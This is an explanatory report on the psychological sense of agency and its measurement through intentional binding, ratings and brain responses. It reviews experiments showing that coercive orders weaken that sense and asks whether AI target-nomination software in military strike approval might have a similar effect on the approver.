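# Reduced sense of agency when acting on orders or automated suggestions

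## What is the sense of agency, and what is an AI target nomination?

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten normally has this feeling, usually without noticing it. Psychologists study it partly because illnesses such as schizophrenia disturb it, and partly because it seems closely related to what people mean when they admit they did something. Several laboratories have reported that it weakens when people act on another person's orders. Some have reported that it also weakens when a machine takes over part of a task, though those results are less consistent.

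Armed forces now use software that picks out possible targets for a person to accept or reject. If an order or a machine's help can weaken the feeling of having done something, people who approve these targets might feel less ownership of the killing than people who found the targets themselves. Assessing that claim first requires distinguishing some terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

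### The feeling and the judgement

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) compares the sense of agency to being in the driving seat of one's own actions. The experience is much fainter than seeing a colour, which makes it hard to measure. Researchers either ask people how much control they felt or look for an indirect sign, such as a distorted estimate of the time between a key press and its result.

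Moore also separates a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is a background sense of control that accompanies a voluntary movement while the person is thinking about something else. The judgement is an explicit conclusion, "I did that", based on beliefs and the situation as well as the movement. The two can disagree. If someone alone in a room presses a key and something unexpected happens, the mismatch may weaken the feeling of agency, yet the person may still conclude that they caused the event because nobody else was there. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, a more recent paper, distinguishes the two partly by timing, with the feeling arising with the action and the judgement coming afterwards, open to the influence of cultural frameworks.

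So an officer's account to an interviewer months after a strike is a judgement. It may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what the officer felt at the time.

### Cause, control, responsibility and guilt

People can feel agency over things they did not cause. Many pedestrian crossing buttons do nothing because timers run the lights, but Moore notes that most people who press them never notice. People can also lack that feeling over their own movements. Moore quotes a patient with schizophrenia who reported that "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them".

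Control is the power to make an outcome go one way or another, which is different from causing it. A dice player causes the number that comes up but has no control over it. In the 1960s, the sociologist James Henslin watched cab drivers in St. Louis throw the dice harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one, as if they could control the result.

Military policy writing can use "agency" in a different sense. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses "human agency" to mean the capacity to make choices and act, which is close to control, rather than the feeling of agency. An army could preserve that capacity while its officers felt less and less that their actions were their own. It could also leave them with the feeling but little actual control. In this report, "sense of agency" always refers to the feeling.

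Moral and legal responsibility depend on what a person did, what they knew and what they owed to others. Writers on the sense of agency often infer responsibility, or its absence, from the feeling of agency. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency*, a 2025 paper on brain stimulation, says that people who do not experience agency over their actions may not be legally responsible for them, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* treats self-agency as a basis for legal responsibility. A person acting under a delusion may well have an excuse, but it doesn't follow that an officer who felt somewhat detached while approving a strike has one too. The law on that point needs separate treatment.

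Felt responsibility, which sits between the two, is how responsible a person says they feel for a decision or an outcome, usually as a rating. It often rises and falls with the sense of agency, but a general can feel heavily responsible for a shot that a subordinate fired, with no sense of having fired it. In reviewing research on orders, *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* credits Stanley Milgram, known for his obedience experiments, with finding that people who harm others on orders feel less responsible, and Emilie Caspar and her colleagues with finding that such people have a weaker sense of agency.

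Guilt, unlike the sense of agency, requires a moral judgment. A gunner may feel fully in control of a shot and feel no guilt, because he thinks the shot was right. The sole survivor of an ambush may feel terrible guilt over deaths he did nothing to cause. We can therefore infer very little about an approver's sense of agency from her lack of guilt after a strike.

### Orders, suggestions and automation

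An order is an instruction from someone with the authority to give it, and refusing it brings a penalty. A suggestion is a proposal, from a colleague or a program, that the recipient may turn down without disobeying anyone. Automation means that a machine does part of a task, whether or not it also makes suggestions.

Automation comes in levels. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes a flight simulator experiment in which participants steered an aircraft away from other traffic under four autopilot settings. Software detected the conflict at every setting. At the lowest, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second, the software chose the heading and the participant dialled it in and engaged it. At the third, the participant only pressed the button. At the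 highest, the software did all of this while the participant watched.

Pressing one button to carry out a finished solution looks much like approving a target. But participants were told to engage the solution without being asked to evaluate it, and a bad heading in the simulator could not kill anyone.

Orders and suggestions also differ. An order decides what the person is to do, attaches a penalty to refusing, and brings in somebody else who can take the blame. A suggestion from software does the first only weakly and may do neither of the others. If people feel less agency under orders because they fear the consequences of refusing, or because they can pass the blame upwards, a suggestion they are free to ignore should change little. If they feel less agency because somebody else made the choice, a suggestion might have almost the same effect as an order. An experiment on orders alone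 cannot distinguish these explanations, so its result does not necessarily apply to a person acting on a software suggestion.

In practice, orders and automated suggestions also overlap. A commander who tells staff to clear a queue of proposed targets by dawn has not ordered any particular strike, but the staff now face a downside each time they reject a target.

### From detection to strike

Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, a target can be any area, structure, object, person or group of people. The United States defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. A target nomination is a proposal to strike a target, which goes to people for approval. People nominated targets long before AI was involved. In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, military components and agencies nominate targets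 and explain how each one relates to the effect the commander wants.

Under the manual's process for strikes planned in advance, staff research a candidate target and open a file on it. Intelligence agencies may vet the target if the commander sees a high risk of misidentifying it. A board or similar body then validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Components nominate validated targets for a given period, planners merge the nominations into one prioritised list, and the commander approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it. A single approval at this level can therefore cover many targets. Targets that turn up at short notice go through a faster process, which the manual divides into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The decision to strike is made in the targeting step, and the order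 goes out in the engaging step.

AI enters this path mainly through decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Bode divides their uses into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and prescribing what to do. Picking out a target for attack is prescriptive, even when the user sees only a label on a video. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box around each one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a labelled target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco,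 2026) adds that once a human approves, the system automatically sends the target data and the fire order to artillery units.

Put together, the manual and these descriptions give roughly this division of labour for a target found at short notice:

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Label objects in video | Analysts check the labels |
| Nomination | Show a labelled object as a possible target | A user selects it |
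| Review | Gather data on the target, nearby forces and civilians | Staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites, and estimate harm to civilians |
| Approval | Rank the weapons available | The approver accepts, rejects or changes the proposal |
| Strike | Send target data and the fire order | A crew fires |
| Assessment | Relay video of the result | Staff judge the damage and whether to strike again |

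The approver's own act is the one in the approval row, though in a small team the same person may also select the target or do some of the review. The software has connected the steps more closely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

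Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, as Defense One (2026) reported in March. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also bar commanders from settling a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Neither rule specifies how much thought the selection requires. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of the process can become ornamental, and Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, argue that safeguards have to start before anyone develops the system. They are concerned with how much control people actually have, while this report is concerned with how much control the person at the end of the process feels.

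### One nomination

Captain Lind, an invented officer, is on night duty in a headquarters. At ten past two a model labels a vehicle in drone video as a rocket launcher. An analyst looks at the vehicle, agrees with the label and passes it on. A colleague finds no protected site nearby and estimates a low risk to the people in a farmhouse two hundred metres away. A military lawyer raises no objection. The software ranks two options, a gun battery that can fire in four minutes and an armed drone that needs eleven. Lind reads for a minute and a half, replays part of the video, picks the battery and approves. The fire order goes out without her typing any of it, and four minutes later she watches the vehicle burn.

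Her approval was one of the causes of the strike, because the battery would not have fired without it. She could veto the strike and choose the weapon, but she had no control over which vehicles the model left unlabeled. Her colleagues' checks don't obviously reduce her responsibility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that intelligence agencies vet a target to clarify its risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Her guilt may depend on what she learns next week about who was in the vehicle. All of these questions can be settled, at least in principle, without knowing what she felt when she pressed the key.

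On another night, Lind spots the same vehicle in the same video herself, concludes that it is a launcher and sends it through the same checks. The key press, the veto, the weapon and the burning vehicle are the same as before, and the only difference is where the idea came from. Does accepting the proposal on the first night feel like deciding, as acting on her own conclusion presumably does?

In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) splits the sense of agency into three levels: the experience of making a decision, of moving one's body and of producing an effect. He argues that research has almost ignored the first. People who work with AI may feel that they pressed the button while something else shaped their intention. He predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of having authored a decision but won't change measures of their agency over the outcome. If he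 is right, Lind would feel on both nights that she had the vehicle destroyed, but on the first night she would feel less that the decision was hers. This is a hypothesis, and Kong outlines an experiment that would compare choices people make themselves with choices they adopt from an AI.

There is a decent case against it. Magistrates sign warrants that police officers have drafted, and it would be odd to assume they feel they have decided nothing. Lind weighed a proposal she was free to refuse, which is a way of deciding. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews evidence that selecting an action may itself shape the sense of control, before any outcome arrives. If so, how actively the approver chooses could matter more than where the proposal came from. Berberian and colleagues also note that agency comes in degrees, so the answer for Lind need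 not be yes or no. If she had approved after two seconds instead of ninety, the record would show the same decision, but her sense of control over it might have been quite different.

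## How is the feeling measured, and does the measure hold up?

An experimenter could ask Captain Lind whether her two nights felt different, but pressures that have little to do with the feeling affect people's answers about their own agency. Many of the experiments on orders and automation therefore measure distortions in people's estimates of time instead, but psychologists now seriously dispute whether these distortions have much to do with agency.

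### Asking people

For explicit measures, researchers ask participants after a trial or a block of trials whether they caused an outcome, how much control they felt, or how responsible they are. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, had people press a key that turned a shape on a screen yellow, then mark how responsible they felt for the change on a line from "not at all" to "a lot". Such ratings at least concern the feeling researchers want to measure, and some theorists accept no other evidence. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, describe the view that we have no reason to think a creature has a sense of agency if it can't report on itself.

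People have reasons to distort their answers. Someone who has just given another person a painful shock may say that it wasn't really up to them. A rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't show whether they believe this or only want the experimenter to believe it. Conversely, an officer who thinks commanders ought to take responsibility for their decisions may rate herself highly because a lower rating would sound like an excuse.

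Participants also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, a 2019 paper, warns of these "demand characteristics" and adds that asking about agency may itself alter the experience. The risk of guessing seems high in studies of orders, because people who press a key freely in one block and on command in the next, rating their responsibility after each, can probably work out the hypothesis.

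The wording of the question also affects what a rating measures. Gutzeit and colleagues' question measures felt responsibility rather than control. Two studies that report different results for "agency ratings" may have asked different questions.

### The clock method

The best-known implicit measure, taken without mentioning agency to the participant, comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). The three University College London researchers sat nine people in front of a clock face on a computer screen, with a single hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials, participants pressed a key whenever they liked. The hand stopped a second or two later, and they reported where it had been when they pressed. In another block, they pressed nothing, heard a tone at a random moment and reported where the hand had been when it sounded.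 These two blocks measured participants' baseline errors in timing a single event.

In the blocks that mattered, the key press caused the tone, which sounded 250 ms later. Participants timed the press in one block and the tone in another. The experimenters then calculated a shift for each event:

*shift = average error when press and tone occur together − average error when the event occurs alone*

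People judged that a key press on its own happened 6 ms later than it did. When a tone followed, they judged the press to be 21 ms late, a shift of 15 ms towards the tone. They judged a tone on its own to be 15 ms late, but a tone they had caused to be 31 ms early, a shift of 46 ms towards the press. Together, the two shifts shortened the perceived gap between press and tone by 61 ms.

For comparison, the experimenters used transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the skull, to make participants' hands twitch, and played the tone 250 ms after the twitch. In another control, they aimed the pulse at a part of the brain where it causes no movement, so participants only heard the device click.

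| First event | Shift in its judged time | Shift in the tone's judged time | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch caused by the pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

People judged voluntary presses and the tones that followed as closer together in time than they were, and involuntary twitches and their tones as farther apart. Haggard and his co-authors concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for linking intentional actions to their effects, and they called the perceived shortening of the interval intentional binding. They speculated that the interval after a twitch might seem longer because the mind treats the event as one it did not cause.

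The evidence was weaker than the experiment's later fame might suggest. The test for the crossover between the two kinds of movement gave p = 0.022 with nine participants. Single judgements varied widely, with standard deviations from 57 to 89 ms, so the method only works when judgements are averaged over many key presses.

A second experiment in the same paper anticipated much of the later argument. Twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 ms later. When the delay stayed the same through a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 ms. When the delays came in random order, the shift at 250 ms was only 32 ms, and at the longer delays the tone shifted slightly the other way. The presses were all equally intentional, yet the size of the binding depended heavily on how soon the tone came and how well people could predict it.

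*Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of clock methods, explains that later researchers split the effect into action binding, where the press seems to happen later, and outcome binding, where the tone seems to happen earlier. Some add the two into a single score, and for about a decade many took a larger score to mean more agency. In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, Coyle (2013) reported that 19 people perceived a 250 ms gap as 207 ms after pressing a button and as 141 ms after tapping their own arm. He inferred that tapping the arm gives people a significantly greater sense of agency. But the tap also produces a sensation in the arm, and it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from that.

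### Estimating the interval

The clock occupies participants' eyes and takes many blocks of trials. Much of the research on orders and machines uses a quicker method, interval estimation. A participant presses a key, something happens a fraction of a second later, and she estimates the delay in milliseconds. The experimenter varies the delay so that she can't give the same answer every time, and usually tells her that it never exceeds a second. In some laboratories, participants instead hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, chose interval estimation because it leaves the eyes free for complicated tasks, though it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome shifted.

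In an invented example, a tone always follows a participant's key press by 500 ms. Her estimates of the interval average 380 ms when she chooses freely whether to press and 440 ms when someone tells her to press. Subtracting each average from the true interval gives binding scores of 120 ms and 60 ms, so binding has apparently halved under orders.

Many papers calculate their scores this way, and Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, object to it. People misjudge short intervals all the time, with or without an action, so the difference between the true interval and the estimate only measures error. Binding is the shortening relative to a baseline, such as a block in which the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down onto the key:

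*binding = baseline estimate − estimate after one's own action*

If the invented participant estimates 460 ms when someone pushes her finger, her binding is 80 ms in the free block and 20 ms under orders. If she estimates 400 ms, it is 20 ms and minus 40 ms. The claim that binding halved therefore depended on her baseline estimate. The difference between the two blocks stays at 60 ms because both are calculated from the same baseline.

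A commander's voice might make any interval seem longer, whoever moves the finger. Suppose a participant estimates the interval after a pushed finger at 460 ms with the voice present and 400 ms without it. If her estimates for her own presses are 440 ms and 380 ms, her binding is 20 ms in both blocks, so the order has changed her perception of time but not her binding. To detect this, an experiment needs a separate baseline for each condition and must compare the two differences.

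This problem arose in an experiment by Mariano and colleagues, which Kong, Vernet and Farnè re-examined. Mariano and colleagues had reported more binding when a light bulb lit up near the participant than when it lit up further away, but they had compared the near and far estimates directly. The binding itself differed by about 11 ms in the computer version of the task and by about 1 ms with real objects.

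Gutzeit and colleagues describe a standard account of time perception in which an internal pacemaker gives off pulses and the brain counts them to judge how long an interval lasts. Binding would result if the pacemaker slowed down between causally linked events, or if people missed some of the pulses because they were attending to what they were doing. In the second case, a more demanding task should shorten estimates too. An approver reading a list of AI recommendations has more to attend to than one who isn't, so her estimates might be shorter regardless of how much agency she feels.

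Participants' estimates also drift towards the middle of the range of intervals they have recently experienced, so they overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. The clock method and interval estimates may not measure the same thing. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Siebertz and Jansen that people's scores on the two are uncorrelated.

### What brain responses add

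People can't tickle themselves, and the usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations their movements will cause and responds less to them. In a paper on supervision tasks, Berberian and his co-authors describe an experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues in which a robotic device transferred the movement of a participant's left hand to her right palm. The touch felt least ticklish when it followed the hand exactly, and more ticklish as the device delayed it by 100, 200 and 300 ms or rotated its direction.

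The same idea applies to sounds. Scalp electrodes record a dip in voltage, called the auditory N1, about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. The dip is typically smaller when people trigger the sound themselves than when they hear the same sound without causing it. Haggard and colleagues cited studies in which self-caused events produced weaker activity in the cortex and felt less intense.

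Unlike ratings and time estimates, the N1 requires no report and arrives too early for a person to adjust it to avoid blame. But it also shrinks when people pay less attention to a sound. An order could easily weaken someone's sense of agency, which should enlarge the N1 because the sound would seem less self-made, and also make them pay less attention, which should shrink it. We therefore can't infer from a smaller N1 in an experiment on orders whether agency rose or fell without an independent check on attention.

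Later brain responses may be closer to the feeling of agency. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on magicians who steer a spectator's choice, reviews earlier work in which participants made sounds and heard them after a delay. One brain response tracked small deviations in timing, and a later one accompanied noticing the delay and feeling less like the author of the sound. Toida concludes that early sensory processing, noticing a mismatch and judging oneself the author should not be treated as a single process.

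### Does binding need an intention?

The 2002 experiment compared a voluntary key press with an involuntary twitch, but the two differ in more than intention. People know roughly when they are about to press a key, whereas the magnetic pulse that causes the twitch takes them by surprise. They also think the key press causes the tone, whereas a twitch produced by a machine doesn't seem to cause anything. Binding might therefore depend on predictability or perceived causation rather than intention.

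Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found that both mechanical causes and intentional actions produced binding, and concluded that binding comes from the causal relation between two events. In a 2015 experiment, he repeated the clock study with a machine pressing the participant's key in place of the magnetic pulse, and binding shrank but did not disappear. The strong repulsion in the original experiment may well be specific to magnetic stimulation. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a 2022 review, argues that the repulsion fits an account based on inferring causes and is hard to explain by intention.

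In his 2019 NeuroBanter blog post *Intentional binding without intentional action*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that when the brain infers that two signals share a cause, it perceives them as closer together in space and time. On that view, an action and its effect are just one case among many. In a study of the same name, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), including Seth, used virtual reality to compare three situations. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand press it while they did nothing, or saw the button go down by itself. The interval between the button press and its effect seemed equally short after the real and recorded presses, and longer when the button moved alone. In a follow-up, people gave higher agency ratings for their own presses than for the recorded ones, even though binding had not differed between the two.

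In the same year, Kirsch and colleagues used the clock in *Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention*. When they made the timing of involuntary movements as predictable as that of voluntary ones, the difference in binding between them disappeared.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, then combined these controls in an interval estimation task. Each trial began with a cross disappearing from the screen, so participants knew roughly when to expect the first event. They pressed a key, had their finger pushed down by the experimenter, or heard a tone. Another tone followed 150, 450 or 750 ms after this first event. A second experiment used a virtual light bulb in place of the tone. Each experiment had 43 participants, compared with nine in the 2002 study.

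The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence that a difference exists, and a value below one third is substantial evidence that it doesn't. With the light bulb, estimates were 245 ms after a person's own press and 238 ms after a pushed finger, and the Bayes factor of 0.15 favoured the hypothesis of no intentional binding. With the tone, they were 287 and 303 ms, a difference in the direction Haggard would predict, but the Bayes factor of 0.82 was inconclusive. Both kinds of movement gave shorter average estimates than the condition with no movement.

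The paper's title is a little stronger than these numbers support. The Bayes factors depend on the size of the expected effect, which the researchers set at 122.5 ms, the largest binding in an earlier study. Their own check showed that the light-bulb result would no longer count as substantial evidence against intentional binding if they had set the expected effect below 57 ms. The experiments make a large effect of intention very unlikely but do not rule out a small one, particularly with sounds.

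The wider literature also suggests a small effect. Gutzeit and colleagues report that a 2019 review by Tanaka and colleagues put binding in interval-estimation studies at an average of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.41. That average compares actions with whatever baseline each study used, and the review found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. By a standard calculation, a study needs roughly 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 within the same people. Many studies in this field have used far fewer.

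### The defenders' reply

Wiesing and Zimmermann made the most direct reply to the virtual-reality study. They suspected that it had missed a real difference because estimates tend to drift towards the middle, so they repeated its three conditions in three experiments with 26 participants each. In every experiment, people judged the interval shorter after their own press than after a recorded one. Their explanation for the original result failed, though, because presenting equal delays together in blocks should have reduced the drift and did not detectably do so. They now suspect that the earlier team's hand-tracking equipment was imprecise.

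The disagreement looks smaller with the average estimates side by side (in milliseconds, so a lower number means a shorter perceived interval):

| Experiment | Own press | Press without intention | No hand movement shown or felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 | 303 (finger pushed) | 336 (two tones) |
| Kong and colleagues, light bulb | 245 | 238 (finger pushed) | 274 (bulb appears, then lights) |
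| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 | 335 (recorded hand) | 308 (button moves alone) |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 | 351 (recorded hand) | 346 (button moves alone) |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 | 410 (recorded hand) | 411 (button moves alone) |

In the Düsseldorf experiments, the participant's real hand lay still while the recorded one moved, so the intention, the command to the muscles and the sensation of the finger going down were all missing. Kong and colleagues pushed the finger down, which supplied the sensation but not the command or the intention, and most of the difference disappeared. Both sets of results make sense if physically moving shortens the interval whether or not the person meant to move. That interpretation supports the sceptics about the role of intention. The Düsseldorf results also count against explaining everything by causation, since the recorded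 hand appeared to cause the tone but produced no more binding than a button moving alone.

Other defenders accept that causation matters but deny that it is enough. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* (2021) argues that intentional binding requires both a causal link and an intention. A brain-machine interface study, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), offers some support for the idea that intention affects perceived timing. Electrical stimulation closed a participant's hand, either when a decoder detected his intention in his brain signals or at arbitrary moments. When he had intended the movement, he perceived it as considerably earlier, and so closer to the intention. But the judged time of the tone that followed did not change. Intention seems to have shifted the perceived time of the action but not of the outcome, and the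 standard measures depend on both.

An experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues casts doubt on binding as a measure of the feeling of agency. They compared key presses that plainly had an effect with equally voluntary presses that seemed to have none. In the first condition, the press turned a steady white shape yellow. In the control condition, shapes kept changing colour at random, and participants pressed a key for one of them. Its last change came after the press but looked like another random change. Participants reproduced the interval between the press and the colour change by holding down a key. They underestimated it by 131 ms when the press plainly worked and by 143 ms when it seemed to do nothing, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. Binding also did not differ detectably among the quarter of participants with the lowest responsibility ratings in the control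 condition, whose ratings averaged 90% when the press plainly worked and 5% when it seemed to do nothing.

The control condition should have reduced binding if binding depended on intending to produce an effect, or if it depended on perceived causation, since people did not think they had caused the change. Buehner and Humphreys had found in 2009 that an action without a causal link produces no binding, so the two studies conflict. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people group in time any events that seem to belong to one episode. That may be right, but a press followed by the end of the flickering is fairly noticeable, and someone who rates her responsibility at 5% might still perceive the two events as linked.

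In their January 2026 review of the evidence on distance, Kong, Vernet and Farnè describe binding as a measure of several things at once, including causality, predictability and bodily sensation. They also point out that binding is an implicit measure of the sense of agency because people aren't asked about agency, which doesn't imply that they have a second, implicit sense of agency.

### When ratings and binding disagree

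If ratings and binding measured the same feeling, people with stronger binding should give higher ratings, and conditions that lower one should lower the other. Dewey and Knoblich tested the first prediction in 2014 and found no significant correlation between people's ratings and either their binding or the weakening of self-caused sounds. These two implicit measures did not correlate with each other either.

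Later work is mixed on whether binding matches reported agency. *Beyond the "urge to move"*, a 2014 review, says that binding goes with explicit judgements of control "in some cases". *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a study from March 2026, had people act jointly with a human or a computer partner. Binding was much the same with either partner. In human pairs, participants who reported more agency also showed more binding, and those who led the movement scored higher on both measures than those who followed. With the computer, which dominated the interaction, the link between reported agency and binding disappeared. *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, a 2025 paper, found that binding fell as people learned, although people who perform better generally report more agency.

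Studies of choice, the factor that matters most for orders and suggestions, also give inconsistent results. Toida cites one experiment in which having more actions to choose from increased binding, and another in which choosing the action raised agency ratings but did not change binding. He argues that binding reflects the link between an action and its outcome, and that we can infer little from it about where the choice came from. If he is right, binding is a poor way to compare Lind's two nights.

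In October 2026, Didion and colleagues reported the split between interval estimates and ratings in people using computers. Participants pressed a key to give an instruction, a computer carried it out, and an outcome followed. Interval estimates suggested that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but none over the final outcome. Yet when the outcome was meaningful and the instruction specific, they judged that they had caused it. The researchers conclude that people have no instinctive feeling of agency over such outcomes and that designers should prompt them to reflect on their responsibility. That conclusion assumes that binding measures the feeling. If binding instead reflects timing and sensory cues, the extra step may have weakened those cues, and the ratings may be the better measure.

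Binding is also subject to the bias that makes ratings suspect. In an experiment reported in *It's Not My Fault* (2012), participants' key presses led to a tone that signalled winning money, losing money or neither. Binding was weaker for losses than for wins or neutral outcomes, which didn't differ from each other. People may feel less agency over bad results, or unpleasant events may distort their judgements of time. Experiments on orders usually involve a bad result for somebody, so the harm has to be equal in the conditions they compare.

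### Reading the later experiments

Part of the dispute over intention matters less for experiments on orders, because participants press the key themselves in both the free-choice and coerced blocks, so there is no need to compare willed and unwilled movements. Other differences between the blocks could still alter time judgements, such as a voice giving the order, a different delay, a less predictable outcome, more harm or a distracted participant. If the blocks match on these and binding still falls under orders, the press and its outcome probably seem less closely linked to the participant. That bears on agency even if binding has nothing to do with intention, because feeling that one caused an event is part of the sense of agency. It doesn't show that participants felt less responsible, and it is even weaker evidence about whether they were less responsible.

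If ratings fall while binding stays steady, this supports the claim that people judge themselves less responsible, or wish to say so. The lower ratings could also reflect a change in who seems to have made the decision, which binding may not measure. To separate a changed judgement from blame avoidance, an experimenter can ask anonymously, ask about control as well as responsibility, and include harmless outcomes, where there is no blame to avoid.

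The opposite pattern, weaker binding with steady ratings, is harder to interpret. People might be claiming more ownership than they felt, perhaps because they were trained to, or their time estimates might have shifted for reasons unrelated to agency. The two kinds of measure disagreed for military cadets who received AI advice in a simulated strike task, and neither kind is automatically more reliable. A fall in both is better evidence of a reduced sense of agency than a fall in one, because ratings and time estimates have mostly different weaknesses, though a bad outcome can lower both.

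An unchanged binding score deserves the least weight. In the colour-change experiment, binding did not change even though felt responsibility fell sharply, so an unchanged score doesn't show that agency is intact. A study with 30 participants would also miss a true difference as small as 0.30 standard deviations between two conditions more than half the time.

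## Do people feel less agency when they are ordered to harm someone?

Stanley Milgram measured how far people would go in giving apparently painful electric shocks when an experimenter told them to, but he did not systematically study how it felt to act on those orders. It is also unclear how many of his participants believed they were hurting anyone, because an actor played the victim.

Half a century later, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the feeling of agency itself, using real harm and no actors.

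### The 2016 experiments

Sixty female students at University College London took part in pairs of strangers. In each pair, one woman was the agent and the other the victim, and they swapped roles halfway through, so each knew what she was doing to the other. They sat face to face with a keyboard between them. On each trial, the agent pressed one of two keys, one that earned her 5p and harmed the victim and one that did neither. The harm was a 5p loss in one group (39 women in the final analysis) and a painful shock that made the victim's hand visibly twitch in the other (19 women).

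A tone followed 200, 500 or 800 ms after the agent's keypress, whichever key she pressed, and she wrote down her estimate of the delay. The researchers took a longer estimate as a sign of less binding and so of less agency.

In the free-choice block of 60 trials, the agent decided for herself whether to do harm while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the coerced block, the experimenter stood next to her, watched her and told her before every key press whether to do harm. Two control blocks involved no money or pain. In the active control, the agent pressed the space bar whenever she liked. In the passive control, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the space bar at an unpredictable moment.

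Agents often did harm when nobody told them to, taking money on an average of 34 of the 60 free trials or giving shocks on an average of 31. Women who had played the victim first tended to give more shocks if they had received more.

The team repeated the shock version in Brussels with 20 women, recorded their brain responses, and afterwards asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible they had felt in each block.

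In the first experiment, agents' estimates averaged 370 ms when they chose freely and 437 ms under orders. In the second, they averaged 366 and 424.5 ms. Differences of this size would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.001). The second experiment also gave these results:

| Measure | Free choice | Under orders | Active control | Passive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility rating (0 to 100) | 86.9 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 17.9 |
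| Size of the auditory N1 (microvolts) | −10.7 | −8.2 | −11.1 | −10.0 |

In both experiments, estimates under orders did not differ detectably from those made after the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key. Caspar and her co-authors conclude that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones. The evidence for this is weak, because an experiment with 20 people can easily miss a real difference, and the passive control also lacked the order, the money and the pain. Participants also seem to have distinguished the two situations, since they rated themselves about twice as responsible for a key press they were told to make as for one the experimenter made with their finger.

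The N1 result is harder to interpret. A more negative figure means a larger response, so the N1 was smaller under orders. A tone that seemed less self-caused should have produced a larger one. The N1 was even smaller than when the participant's finger was pushed. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the tones came too late after the key press for the usual dampening to occur, and that people process the outcomes of their actions less when someone else dictates those actions. Reduced attention to the tone could explain the drop equally well.

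### Why the researchers call it an effect of the setting

Agents typically judged the delay as longer when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves, whether they hurt the victim or left the victim alone. If this happened because they wanted to distance themselves from hurting somebody, the delay should have seemed longer mainly when they did hurt somebody.

The effect was also similar for lost money and for shocks, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the difference between how often each woman chose harm and how often the experimenter ordered it. In the money group, the interval seemed shorter to agents when they took the money (352 ms) than when they left it (375 ms). The researchers therefore describe the change as "a contextual effect of receiving coercive instructions". They think being under orders weakens the link between an action and its outcome, whatever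 the order is.

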